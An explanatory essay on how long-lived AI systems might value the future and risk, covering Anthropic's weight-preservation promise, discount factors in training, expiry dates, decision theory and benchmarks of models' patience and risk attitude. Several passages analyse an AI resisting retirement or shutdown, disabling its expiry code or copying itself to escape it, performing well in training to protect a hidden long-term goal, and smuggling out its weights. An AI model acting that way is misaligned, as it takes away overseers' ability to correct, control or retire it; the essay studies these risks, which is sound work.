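Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily inside the company after the promise was made. One reason is safety, because Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to resist retirement if the circumstances give them less cause for concern. It also interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

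This promise greatly reduces the hazard for an AI that cares about the survival of its weights for its own sake. The remaining danger is that the company fails, loses the files or deletes them. If the chance of this were 3% a year, such an AI would value a benefit ten years away at 74% of its full value.

An AI that wants to make paperclips gains nothing from storage alone, because files on a disk make no paperclips. What matters to it is the chance that someone will run the weights again and let it pursue its goal. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of retirement each year, and that developers keep one in five retired models at work indefinitely while the rest never run again. The chance that the model is working after t years is then

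0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^t

A benefit ten years away is worth about 20% of its full value, compared with 0.1% if retirement is always final. Beyond ten years, the AI hardly discounts any further. So even a modest chance of a long second career would make an AI much more patient about the distant future, but would change its attitude to the coming year much less.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the retired model remains available to paying users of its chat service and to software developers on request. Anthropic also agreed to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months. It has not committed to doing the same for other models. Such an arrangement would benefit a model whose goal was to write essays, but would do little for one whose goal was to run factories.

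In its retirement interview, Claude Opus 3 described itself as at peace with retirement and expressed hope that its "spark" would endure in future models. An agent that cared more about its successors than about its own weights might give this answer. Anthropic cautions that an interview's context can bias a model's replies, so the interview is weak evidence about what the model would choose if it had something to lose.

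A promise to preserve an AI's weights can affect its choices only if the AI knows about the promise and believes it. Developers may also have good reason to break it. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström considers a model with dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons or improving itself. He argues that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. A misaligned AI might therefore expect its weights to be safe while it behaved well, but at much greater risk if its developer caught it doing something dangerous. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the same promise, welcomes it as a precedent but finds the case for its direct benefits weaker than it first appears.

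### How training affects patience

An AI that was certain to last forever might still not care about the future. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man could be excellent at predicting and planning, even though philosophers may call his indifference irrational. An AI that cared only about the next hour could likewise be highly intelligent.

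Omohundro describes a chess robot that resists being turned off because it would play no more games once off. It would do this if it wanted to win as many games as possible over its whole future. If it wanted only to win the current game, it would have no reason to resist once that game was over.

Which kind of goal an AI has depends largely on its training. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. A common measure of success is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one attempt at a task:

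G = R₀ + dR₁ + d²R₂ + … + d^T R_T

Here R₀ is the immediate reward, R_T is the reward at the last step, and d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one if d is 0.99, and 90% as much if d is 0.999. How much patience a given d implies in ordinary time depends on the length of a step. With d at 0.99, a reward counts for half as much if it is 69 steps away, which is about a minute if each step takes a second and over two months if each takes a day.

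The discount factor used in training directly affects which behaviour is rewarded, but the AI need not adopt it as its own discount rate. If d is low, training favours an AI that takes small rewards quickly over one that works towards large rewards later. Episode length has a similar effect. Rewards after the last step do not count, so training never directly rewards an AI for a sacrifice whose benefits come only after the episode ends.

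An AI could still acquire long-term goals from training on short episodes. Suppose a developer trains an AI to make as much money as possible in a simulated hour of trading. The AI might end up wanting the most money at the end of the hour, or the most money in the long run. If the simulation has no way to save money for later, both goals lead to identical trades, so training won't favor either. If there is a way to save, an AI with the long-term goal will tend to set money aside and score worse, so training should make it more like an AI with the short-term goal.

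That correction could fail if the AI understood that it was in training. An AI that wanted to protect a long-term goal would have a reason to score well in every simulated hour, so that training would not change that goal. Short episodes make long-term goals less useful for earning reward, but do not rule them out.

Language models also learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning. Some of that writing is by people who want their money today and some is by people who plan for their grandchildren, and a model can imitate either. It might choose a smaller payment now over a larger one next year because people often do, even if its weights will last for centuries. It might also give far-sighted advice about a pension that matures long after the model has been taken out of use.

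### Expiry dates and goals with a time limit

Developers could deliberately limit an AI's patience by adding code that shuts it down irreversibly on a set date, after a set number of tasks or at random. An AI that valued only its own work and knew it would be shut down in exactly two years would not discount benefits before that date and would place no value on later ones. If it instead had a 50% chance of being shut down each year, it would discount benefits at 69% a year from the start.

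An expiry date is a weak limit on an AI whose goals extend past it. The AI would have a reason to disable the expiry code, make a copy of itself without that code, or find a successor with the same goal. Omohundro expects capable AIs to treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve, for example by building another AI to do what they cannot do themselves. They might treat an expiry date the same way.

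If AIs had a moral status like that of people, building them to expire would also raise an ethical problem, because the developer would be imposing death on a being that need not have died. There would still be prudential reasons to do it. Without an expiry date, people might owe an AI electricity and repairs forever, and if it became a tyrant, they could not wait for it to die.

An AI that cares about nothing after a certain date has no reason to resist being shut down after that date. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at midnight on Friday. It also has no reason to remove this time limit, because a future self that cared about Saturday's paperclips might make fewer by Friday. The tendency to protect goals would make unwanted long-term goals hard to remove, but here it would help keep the time limit in place.

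The AI could still do a great deal of damage before Friday, and it would not care about harm that came later. It might take out a loan due on Monday, or run a machine until it broke. The developer would also have to make sure that training had given the AI this time limit, which is difficult if an AI with a longer-term goal would behave the same way in every test.

Steep discounting limits an AI's patience less strictly than an end date does, because a delayed benefit never becomes completely worthless. An AI that halved the value of a benefit for each day of delay would value a benefit thirty days away at about a billionth of its full worth, but it would still give up nine paperclips today for ten billion paperclips in thirty days.

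Either limit makes an AI less suitable for long projects. A company that wants an AI to run a factory for five years needs it to give some weight to the fifth year. The company could instead use a series of AIs whose goals each end after a month, but then each AI's goal would have to include the condition of the factory at the end of its month.

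## Would an AI be closer to risk-neutral over resources than people are?

Patience and willingness to gamble are separate traits, so a very patient AI could still refuse most gambles. Whether an AI would be closer to risk-neutral over resources than people are depends on which human reasons for caution also apply to software, and on whether a longer life adds reasons to gamble.

### Why people avoid large gambles

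Much of people's caution with money comes from what they use it for. A person has one body and limited waking hours, so the first part of an income goes on food and housing and the rest on things that matter less. Someone who earns $40,000 a year would therefore refuse to swap it for an even chance of $80,000 or nothing. An AI has no such needs unless training has given it something similar, and it can use extra computing power to run more copies of itself. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, a second factory may be worth as much to it as the first.

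People also avoid gambles that could ruin them, because someone who has lost everything cannot take good opportunities later. An AI that needs resources to get more resources has the same reason for caution. Having many copies would not protect it if the developer responded to a failed gamble by shutting them all down.

Natural selection may also have made people especially averse to shared risks. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that in a changing environment, selection favours individuals that are less averse to risks that strike each of them separately than to risks that strike everyone at once. Suppose that cautious animals always leave three offspring, while bold ones have an even chance of leaving one or six. If each bold animal's luck is independent, the bold population grows by a factor of 3.5 per generation. After 20 generations,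 it is about 22 times as large as a cautious population that started at the same size. But if the number for all bold animals depends on the weather, then after ten good and ten bad generations there are about 58 cautious animals for every bold one.

In *The origin of risk aversion* (2014), Zhang, Brennan and Lo likewise found that selection produces risk aversion when reproductive risk is correlated across a population. According to Heller and Nehama, a population can grow fastest in the long run if its members have logarithmic utility for shared risks and linear utility for independent ones. These utilities are over offspring, not money. A coin-toss bet between two colleagues is an independent risk, so this theory alone would not explain why people refuse such a bet. People could still have evolved to be cautious with food or money if each extra unit added less than the one before to the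 number of children they raised.

But selection does not always favour caution. In the simulations of *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, increasing the number of competing types in a finite population led to risky preferences. The paper suggests that human risk aversion may have survived because it comes with other, more useful traits.

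AI systems have no such evolutionary history. Standard reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the average reward over many attempts, which favours risk neutrality over reward, but this is not the same as risk neutrality over resources. For example, if a coding task gives the same reward to any program that passes its tests, computing power beyond what the task needs earns no extra reward. A language model may also have learned caution from human writing, just as it may have learned impatience, so only experiments can establish how cautious a particular model is.

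### How the danger of ruin affects risk-taking

The danger of ruin can make a risk-neutral agent either cautious or reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that tries to maximize its average total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Gains and losses change its budget, and if the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop for good.

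One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user ends the conversation if this falls to zero. The assistant has three ways to reply:

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average with one round left and a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
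| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The last two columns differ because an assistant with a budget of 10 cannot lose more than 10. It therefore chooses the very detailed answer, even though that answer has the worst possible result for the user. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice, because it would still lose only 10. Its developer would have to increase the reward for a safer answer instead.

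With a low budget and a long conversation ahead, the assistant asks for more detail until it has built up some satisfaction. If 200 rounds remain, worth up to 7 units each, a 5% chance of ending the conversation lowers its expected total by about 70 units. At low budgets, the assistant stops choosing the very detailed answer at some point between 100 and 200 remaining rounds. Once its budget is large enough, it chooses the moderate answer, which has the best average.

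Jarne Ornia and colleagues call these patterns risk-averse, risk-seeking and risk-neutral, but the agent's utility is linear in all three cases and only its circumstances differ. In this model a longer life makes a poor agent more cautious, so an ageless AI with few resources would be careful if it had a long future ahead but might gamble a week before its retirement. The model assumes that the agent knows all the odds and plans perfectly. It also assumes that nothing after its ruin matters to the agent, whereas an AI that wanted paperclips would still value those that others made after it was gone.

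### Samuelson's bet

The usual argument that a long life makes an agent risk-neutral relies on the law of large numbers. Over enough independent gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. An agent that will face thousands of favourable gambles might therefore be expected to accept them all.

The economist Paul Samuelson, who is not the Samuelson of the evolutionary models, attacked this argument in 1963. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he describes offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses bring in $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss.

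A CARA agent cannot consistently give this answer. The table shows the certainty equivalent of the bets for three agents. A negative figure is the amount the agent would pay to avoid the bets.

| Agent | One toss | One hundred tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $50 | $5,000 |
| CARA, α = 0.001 | $39 | $3,879 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | −$36 | −$3,554 |

The agent with α at 0.001 accepts one toss and any larger number. The agent with α at 0.01 refuses one toss and would pay $3,554 to avoid a hundred of them. Agents accept the toss if their α is below about 0.0048 and refuse it if their α is higher. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalent of a set of independent bets is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents, so if one toss is unattractive, each further toss makes the set less attractive.

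Samuelson proved more generally that if an agent would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach, it must also refuse any series of such bets. In a series of 100 coin tosses, the agent would rather skip the last toss whatever happened in the first 99, so it prefers 99 tosses to 100. For the same reason it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each a hundredth of the size. The CARA agent with α at 0.01 would accept a hundred tosses that each paid $2 or cost $1, and would value them together at about $49, close to their average total payoff of $50. Dividing one risk into many small, independent parts makes an agent safer, but adding more risks of the same size does not.

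But Samuelson also noted that a long series can be worth accepting if the agent would accept single tosses once it was richer, provided that losses would not be infinitely bad. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson calculates how long the series would have to be for a donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the risky option becomes the better policy only after more than 2,540 repetitions. If it is the logarithm of one plus the number cured, at least 5,060 repetitions are needed.

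Wilkinson also claims, too broadly, that repetition eventually leads to risk-neutral choices for any agent whose absolute risk aversion steadily rises or falls with wealth. Suppose an agent's α falls from 0.02 towards 0.01, but never below it, as the agent grows richer. It would refuse Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth, so by his theorem it would refuse any number of tosses. Repetition can make an agent accept a gamble only if the agent would accept that gamble once at some level of wealth it could reach.

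Where the long-run argument works, it depends on the number of independent gambles rather than the number of years. An AI that handles a million small tasks a day could face more gambles in an afternoon than a person does in a lifetime. For the argument to apply, the AI would also need to judge its choices as a single policy and keep to that policy after a run of losses. Even then, for any fixed number of future gambles, a moderately cautious agent will still refuse some risky option if the stakes are high enough. Making many small bets might therefore make an AI nearly risk-neutral about small bets without making it willing to stake everything it has on a single bet.

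### Longer horizons and investment

A long-lived agent can also reinvest its winnings, which Samuelson's bet does not allow. In 1969, Samuelson and Robert Merton each studied an agent that repeatedly divides its wealth between a safe and a risky asset. They found that for a CRRA agent, the best share to put in the risky asset does not depend on how long the agent will keep investing.

The reason is easiest to see when the agent cares only about its final wealth. Let w be its starting wealth and R₁, R₂ and so on the factors by which its wealth grows each year. Final wealth is then w × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T. If the yearly returns are independent and γ is not 1, the average that determines the agent's expected utility splits into separate parts:

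E[final wealth^(1−γ)] = w^(1−γ) × E[R₁^(1−γ)] × … × E[R_T^(1−γ)]

The share chosen for a given year affects only that year's part, so the agent can choose it without considering how many years remain. With γ = 1 the utility is a logarithm, and the parts add instead of multiplying. If the agent can adjust its holdings continuously, the best share is

share = (average risky return − safe return) / (γ × variance of the risky return)

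Suppose the risky asset returns an average of 4 percentage points more than the safe one, with a standard deviation of 20%. An agent with γ = 1 puts all its wealth in the risky asset, one with γ = 2 puts in half, and one with γ = 4 puts in a quarter. These shares are the same whether the agent invests for one year or a thousand.

The result assumes that the agent has no other income and that returns are independent from year to year. Young people can often take the risk of holding more shares than retired people because they expect decades of wages, which are a fairly safe form of wealth. An AI would have the same reason to take risks with its savings if it had a reliable income, but not if it lived only on those savings.

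Under other utility functions, a longer horizon can change how much risk an agent takes. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2002) gave a condition for this in terms of risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, risk tolerance is always $100, and for a CRRA agent it is wealth divided by γ. In the simplest case, where the safe asset pays no interest and the agent can bet on or insure against any event, a longer horizon increases risk-taking if the graph of risk tolerance against wealth curves upwards.

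This happens because the agent's risk tolerance today is an average of its tolerances at the levels of wealth it may reach by investing, weighted by market prices rather than actual probabilities. Suppose an agent with $1,000 has a risk tolerance of $1,000. Further investment will leave it with either $500, where its tolerance is $250, or $1,500, where its tolerance is $2,250. If the two outcomes have equal weight, its tolerance today rises to $1,250. For CARA and CRRA agents, the graph of tolerance against wealth is a straight line, so a longer horizon doesn't change their tolerance. If the graph curves downwards, a longer horizon makes the agent more cautious.

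At very long horizons, differences between utility functions matter less. Ross (1999) describes the best policies of agents with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) as natural "attractors" towards which the best policies for other utility functions move as the horizon grows without limit. But the level of that risk aversion, γ, could be 1, 4 or any other number, so this gives no reason to expect an ageless investor to end up risk-neutral.

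### The Kelly rule

Some investors and gamblers argue that anyone with a long horizon should maximise the growth rate of their wealth. John Kelly published the rule for doing this, now called the Kelly criterion, in 1956. For a coin toss that pays the amount staked, the best share of wealth to bet is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning (Elm Wealth, 2016). With a 60% chance of winning, a Kelly player bets 20% of their wealth each time, and their wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run.

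A risk-neutral player who wanted the highest average wealth would bet everything on every toss. After ten tosses, their average wealth would be 6.2 times what they started with, compared with about 1.5 times for the Kelly player. But they would have a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. The high average comes from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten tosses and ending with 1,024 times their starting wealth.

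Over a long enough series, the Kelly player will almost certainly end up richer than anyone who bets a different fixed share. Samuelson objected that the rule is still not best for everyone, because it maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. On the same coin, a CRRA agent with γ = 2 should bet about 10% of its wealth and one with γ = 0.5 about 38%, no matter how many tosses remain. As Ross puts the objection, supporters of the rule in effect treat all other utility functions as irrational.

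Samuelson had also criticised the more general rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. Someone who followed it would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning $1 million and a 49% chance of losing $1 million. Their preferences could also be circular. Suppose X has a 51% chance of a small gain and otherwise a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of a small loss and otherwise a large gain. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time.

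Competition might still favour agents that follow the Kelly rule. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* finds the case for maximising growth much more compelling in population biology than in finance, where it suits only investors with logarithmic utility. If AIs competed for decades by reinvesting what they earned, those that roughly followed the Kelly rule might end up with most of the wealth, whatever their goals. They would be much more cautious than risk-neutral agents, most of which would have lost everything early.

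### Copies that choose alike

An AI could face thousands of gambles at once if many copies of it made the same choice. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) uses a similar idea to argue that some risk-averse agents should act as though they were risk-neutral. The argument relies on evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, including what similar agents will choose. Wilkinson writes about moral decisions by people, who may have many near-duplicates elsewhere in a large universe. AI instances running on the same weights are a more immediate case, and they could also agree openly on a common policy.

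Suppose 1,000 copies can each take $400 for certain or toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing. A single agent with logarithmic utility and $100 would take the $400, because it values the toss at only $232. Now suppose each copy cares about the copies' total wealth and expects the others to choose as it does. They should all toss, because that brings them $500,000 on average, compared with $400,000 for certain, and the chance of ending up with less than $400,000 is below one in a billion.

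The argument fails if each copy cares only about its own money, because the others' winnings then do nothing to reduce its risk. It also requires the gambles to be independent. If all 1,000 copies try to exploit the same flaw in a security system, one repair could defeat them all, so together they face a single large gamble. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may often share risks.

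CARA agents don't accept the argument even when the gambles are independent. With α at 0.01, a CARA agent values one toss at about $69 and 1,000 tosses at about $69,300, so the copies would take the $400,000. Forethought uses this point to argue that reflection would not lead a CARA agent to give up its caution.

Wilkinson agrees that the finite version of the argument fails for CARA agents, but offers an infinite version that is supposed to work for any attitude to risk. Leading cosmological theories suggest that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents like any given one. If they all choose the option with the higher average value, the total within any large enough region will, with probability 1, be better than if they had all chosen the other option. Wilkinson concludes that even a very risk-averse agent should prefer the option with the higher average, since it is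 certain to produce the better outcome.

This version needs a rule for comparing infinite worlds, because CARA utility over an infinite total is at its maximum whatever the agent chooses. It also assumes the agent values benefits equally wherever they occur, so it doesn't apply to an AI that is cautious about its own budget and indifferent to distant strangers. Someone confident that caution is reasonable could reject evidential decision theory instead, as Wilkinson acknowledges.

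### Linear goals and diminishing returns

If neither a long life nor a large number of copies makes an agent risk-neutral in general, an AI's attitude to risk over resources depends largely on how those resources serve its goals. Many discussions of misaligned AI assume linear goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A linear goal need not be strange or selfish. Wilkinson points out that curing one more person of blindness seems equally valuable no matter how many have already been cured, so an AI devoted to curing people might also be risk-neutral about the number of cures.

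However, diminishing returns to resources are so common that one might expect most AIs to have them without special training. Cheap opportunities often run out, as the paperclip-maker's cheap wire does. For some goals, extra resources also stop helping much beyond a certain point. An AI that wants to answer one question correctly, or to keep its weights safe, can do little with a billion dollars that it could not do with a million. If each data centre independently has a 10% yearly chance of losing the weights, storing a second copy in another centre cuts the risk of losing every copy by 9 percentage points, and a third cuts it by only 0.9.

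An AI whose goal is linear in resources could also be cautious if it gave an uncertain gain less weight than its probability. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, an agent might square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so an even chance of $100 or nothing would be worth only $25 to it. An AI might be more likely to abandon this kind of caution on reflection than caution that comes from diminishing returns, because only the first kind violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

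An AI would plausibly get diminishing returns from resources if its goal has a ceiling, but this is less likely if it can pursue the goal on an ever larger scale. For example, each new factory might cost more to build while the AI used up the best sites on Earth, then cost roughly the same if it could keep building the same factory elsewhere. The AI would then be cautious with resources while costs were rising and nearly risk-neutral once they leveled off.

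An AI with diminishing returns to resources might still gather more than it needed as insurance if it expected rivals to seize whatever they could, since holding back might then be riskier. But if its returns diminished sharply enough, it would care only about protecting a small amount. It would have little reason to gamble that amount for a chance at everything, just as most people prefer a salary to a small chance of ruling a country.

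An AI may also have several goals at once, in which case even a weak linear goal can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Take an agent with no wealth whose utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w / 1,000,000

The first part is the CARA function with α at 0.01, and the last part is a small term that is linear in resources. This agent values an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at about $69, just as the pure CARA agent does. It values an even chance of $1 billion or nothing at about $499.5 million, close to the risk-neutral value of $500 million, while the pure CARA agent would still value it at about $69.

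## How patient and how cautious are current language models?

Researchers have begun to offer language models the kinds of choices that economists use to measure patience and risk attitude in people. In these tests, most models have been more patient with money than people are in comparable experiments, and several recent models have been almost risk-neutral about small gambles. But nearly all the choices were hypothetical, and in many of them the model was choosing for someone else, so the results are weak evidence about what an AI would do with its own resources.

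### Money now or money later

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each prompt asked the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. The researchers asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of those trials.

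They then looked for the yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices. If a model always takes the $100 over $105 in a year but always waits for $106, its implied rate is between about 5% and 6%. They also scored how closely each model's choices followed a single rate, where 1 is a perfect match. All but one model scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. The table gives the implied rates for seven of the models.

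| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

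Fourteen of the 16 models had overall rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at 11.4%. Even these two are far below the average of about 33% a year found in experiments with adults, and most of the others are close to the 5% that economists typically use. If language models learned their patience from human writing, it seems to have come from financial advice rather than from accounts of how people behave.

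Newer models were not consistently more patient. The figure fell from 11.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but rose from 5.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for its successor.

For nine of the 16 models, the implied rate was highest at the one-month delay. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had already suggested that language models might discount hyperbolically, which would make the implied rate fall as the delay grows. But the usual hyperbolic formula fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview poorly. Matching its 25% rate at one month requires a k of about 0.25, which gives implied rates of 24% at six months, 22% at one year and 16% at five years. The measured rates at those three delays were only slightly more than half as high.

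Fish and colleagues suggest that models may expect waiting to involve some fixed cost. A flat charge of $1.20 for any wait, plus a steady 11% a year, would imply annual rates of about 25% at one month, 13% at six months and 12% at one year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates were close to these, although its five-year rate was lower than the formula predicts. In one of 20 trials, the model took $100 now over $105 in a month, explaining that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 was too little to justify the bother. These are concerns about risk and inconvenience rather than pure time preference.

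### Whose patience the answers reflect

An implied rate of 5% need not reflect impatience, since a model might have assumed that the user could earn 5% on savings.

The answers also seem to depend little on how long the model itself will last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wait five years for about $157, although it was due to leave service long before then. The choice made sense on behalf of the user, who would presumably still be around to collect the money.

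In a separate run, Fish and colleagues told the models to choose according to a given interest rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%. They offered sums close to the point at which a model following that rate should switch. The 15 models in this run chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so a one-sentence instruction was enough to override a model's usual rate. In a test of 36 user names on six models, the name had no significant effect, while the choice of model explained 98% of the variation. The usual rate therefore looks like a stable default that a model applies when it does not know what the user wants.

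In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how far prompts could move this default. They adapted questions from experiments on people and compared each model's choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later option when the prompt favoured the future, but they adjusted their choices only partly to the identity or location of the person concerned.

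Mazyaki and colleagues also report that the models that reasoned correctly about time took a future-oriented view when deciding for themselves as AIs. These choices bear more directly on the patience of AI systems than choices made for a user, but they have several possible explanations. The models might care about later benefits, or they might have chosen the later payoff only because it was larger. They might also have been playing a role, since much fiction portrays machines as patient.

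Bargaining could show a model's patience without anyone asking about it, because delay makes a deal worth less and the more patient side can hold out for better terms. Fish and colleagues cite an early study of this kind, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), in which Deng and colleagues had two models negotiate. A preliminary analysis suggested that the models had some sort of internal discount factor.

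### Measuring risk attitude with coin tosses

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured risk attitude in a similar way. In their basic game, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no value outside the game. The researchers offered sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, each 50 times, and fitted a curve to the share of times the model took the sure amount. The sure amount at which the curve crossed 50% was the model's certainty equivalent.

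A risk-neutral model should choose the toss when the sure amount is 9 tokens and the sure amount when it is 11. At 10, the toss's average payoff, it could choose either. If it takes the sure 10, the curve crosses 50% about halfway between 9 and 10, so Mikaelson and colleagues treat a score of 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral.

A cautious agent could get the same score, because caution has little effect when the stakes are this small. If each token were a dollar, the CARA agent with α = 0.01, which refuses Samuelson's coin toss, would value this one at $9.50.

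### The drift towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues ran this game on 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. But for the smallest size, it fell from 8.97 to 7.06 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. The middle size was briefly slightly risk-seeking, with a certainty equivalent of 10.02 at GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

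The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them write out their reasoning or showed all 11 sure amounts together. Both conditions make the averages easier to calculate and compare.

Older models usually stated the averages correctly too, but chose by them less often. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using gambles set in realistic situations and one version of the token game. They collected 13,538 answers in which a model had rejected the option with the higher average, and had two other models classify the explanations. Eleven of the 14 models had stated an average in at least 93% of these answers, and the stated average was rarely wrong. Compared with the newer models, most of the older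 ones more often put the details of the situation ahead of the averages.

Newer models engaged less with those details even when they made the same choice. Among answers that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. In six of the seven families, the newer model chose the higher average more often. The exception was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its certainty equivalent for a coin toss for $400 or nothing, presented without a situation, was only about $65.

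This makes the drift harder to interpret. A model that sees a list of payoffs and probabilities may treat it as a math problem and give what it takes to be the textbook answer. Training on calculations could produce this habit without changing how much the model values large amounts of resources. The habit might also have little effect during a long task, where nobody lists the odds and the model may not notice that it is gambling.

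### Larger stakes

The near-neutral scores in the token game don't fully carry over to large sums. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models coin tosses with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each toss paid either half or one and a half times its average, so a toss averaging $10 paid $5 or $15. The table shows how far below the average each model's certainty equivalent fell.

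| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% | within 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% | within 4% |

The prompt stated the average payoff of each toss, so the models did not have to calculate it. GPT-5.6 Sol would still have accepted about $9.2 million instead of a toss worth $10 million on average, although it was almost perfectly risk-neutral in the token game. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four models that became more cautious as stakes rose may be copying people, who do the same, or that safety training may have made them careful about serious decisions. They do not know why the other two models did not respond to stakes.

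Caution grows with the stakes far more slowly than constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) implies. Opus 5 gave up 5% of the average payout to avoid a coin toss for $5 or $15. A CARA agent would do the same if its risk-aversion coefficient, α, were about 0.04. But that agent would swap a toss for $5 million or $15 million for a sure amount only about $17 above $5 million, while Opus 5 required about $8.5 million.

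The results look more like constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). A CRRA agent with γ = 1 and $100,000 in savings would be almost risk-neutral about the $10 toss, but would accept a sure payment about 13% below the average payout in place of the $10 million toss. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar but weaker pattern. If models are cautious in this way, their caution differs from the kind Forethought recommends. The experiment does not show how they would treat a gamble that could ruin them, because even the losing side of each toss paid half the average.

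### Payoffs in computing power

An AI has little obvious use for money of its own, so Mikaelson and colleagues also tried payoffs that might matter more to it. They returned to the token game and varied who would receive the tokens. In some versions, they told the model that the final number of tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores the recipient got, and that more cores would help the recipient with future tasks. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models. The table gives certainty equivalents in tokens.

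| Model | For itself | For itself, as GPU cores | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

Of the nine models in the experiment, only Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became reliably more cautious when their own tokens stood for GPU cores. None became bolder. The lack of a reliable change in most models could mean that they are close to risk-neutral over small amounts of computing power, or that they ignored the sentence about GPUs and did the same calculation as before. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers regardless of who received the tokens or what they stood for.

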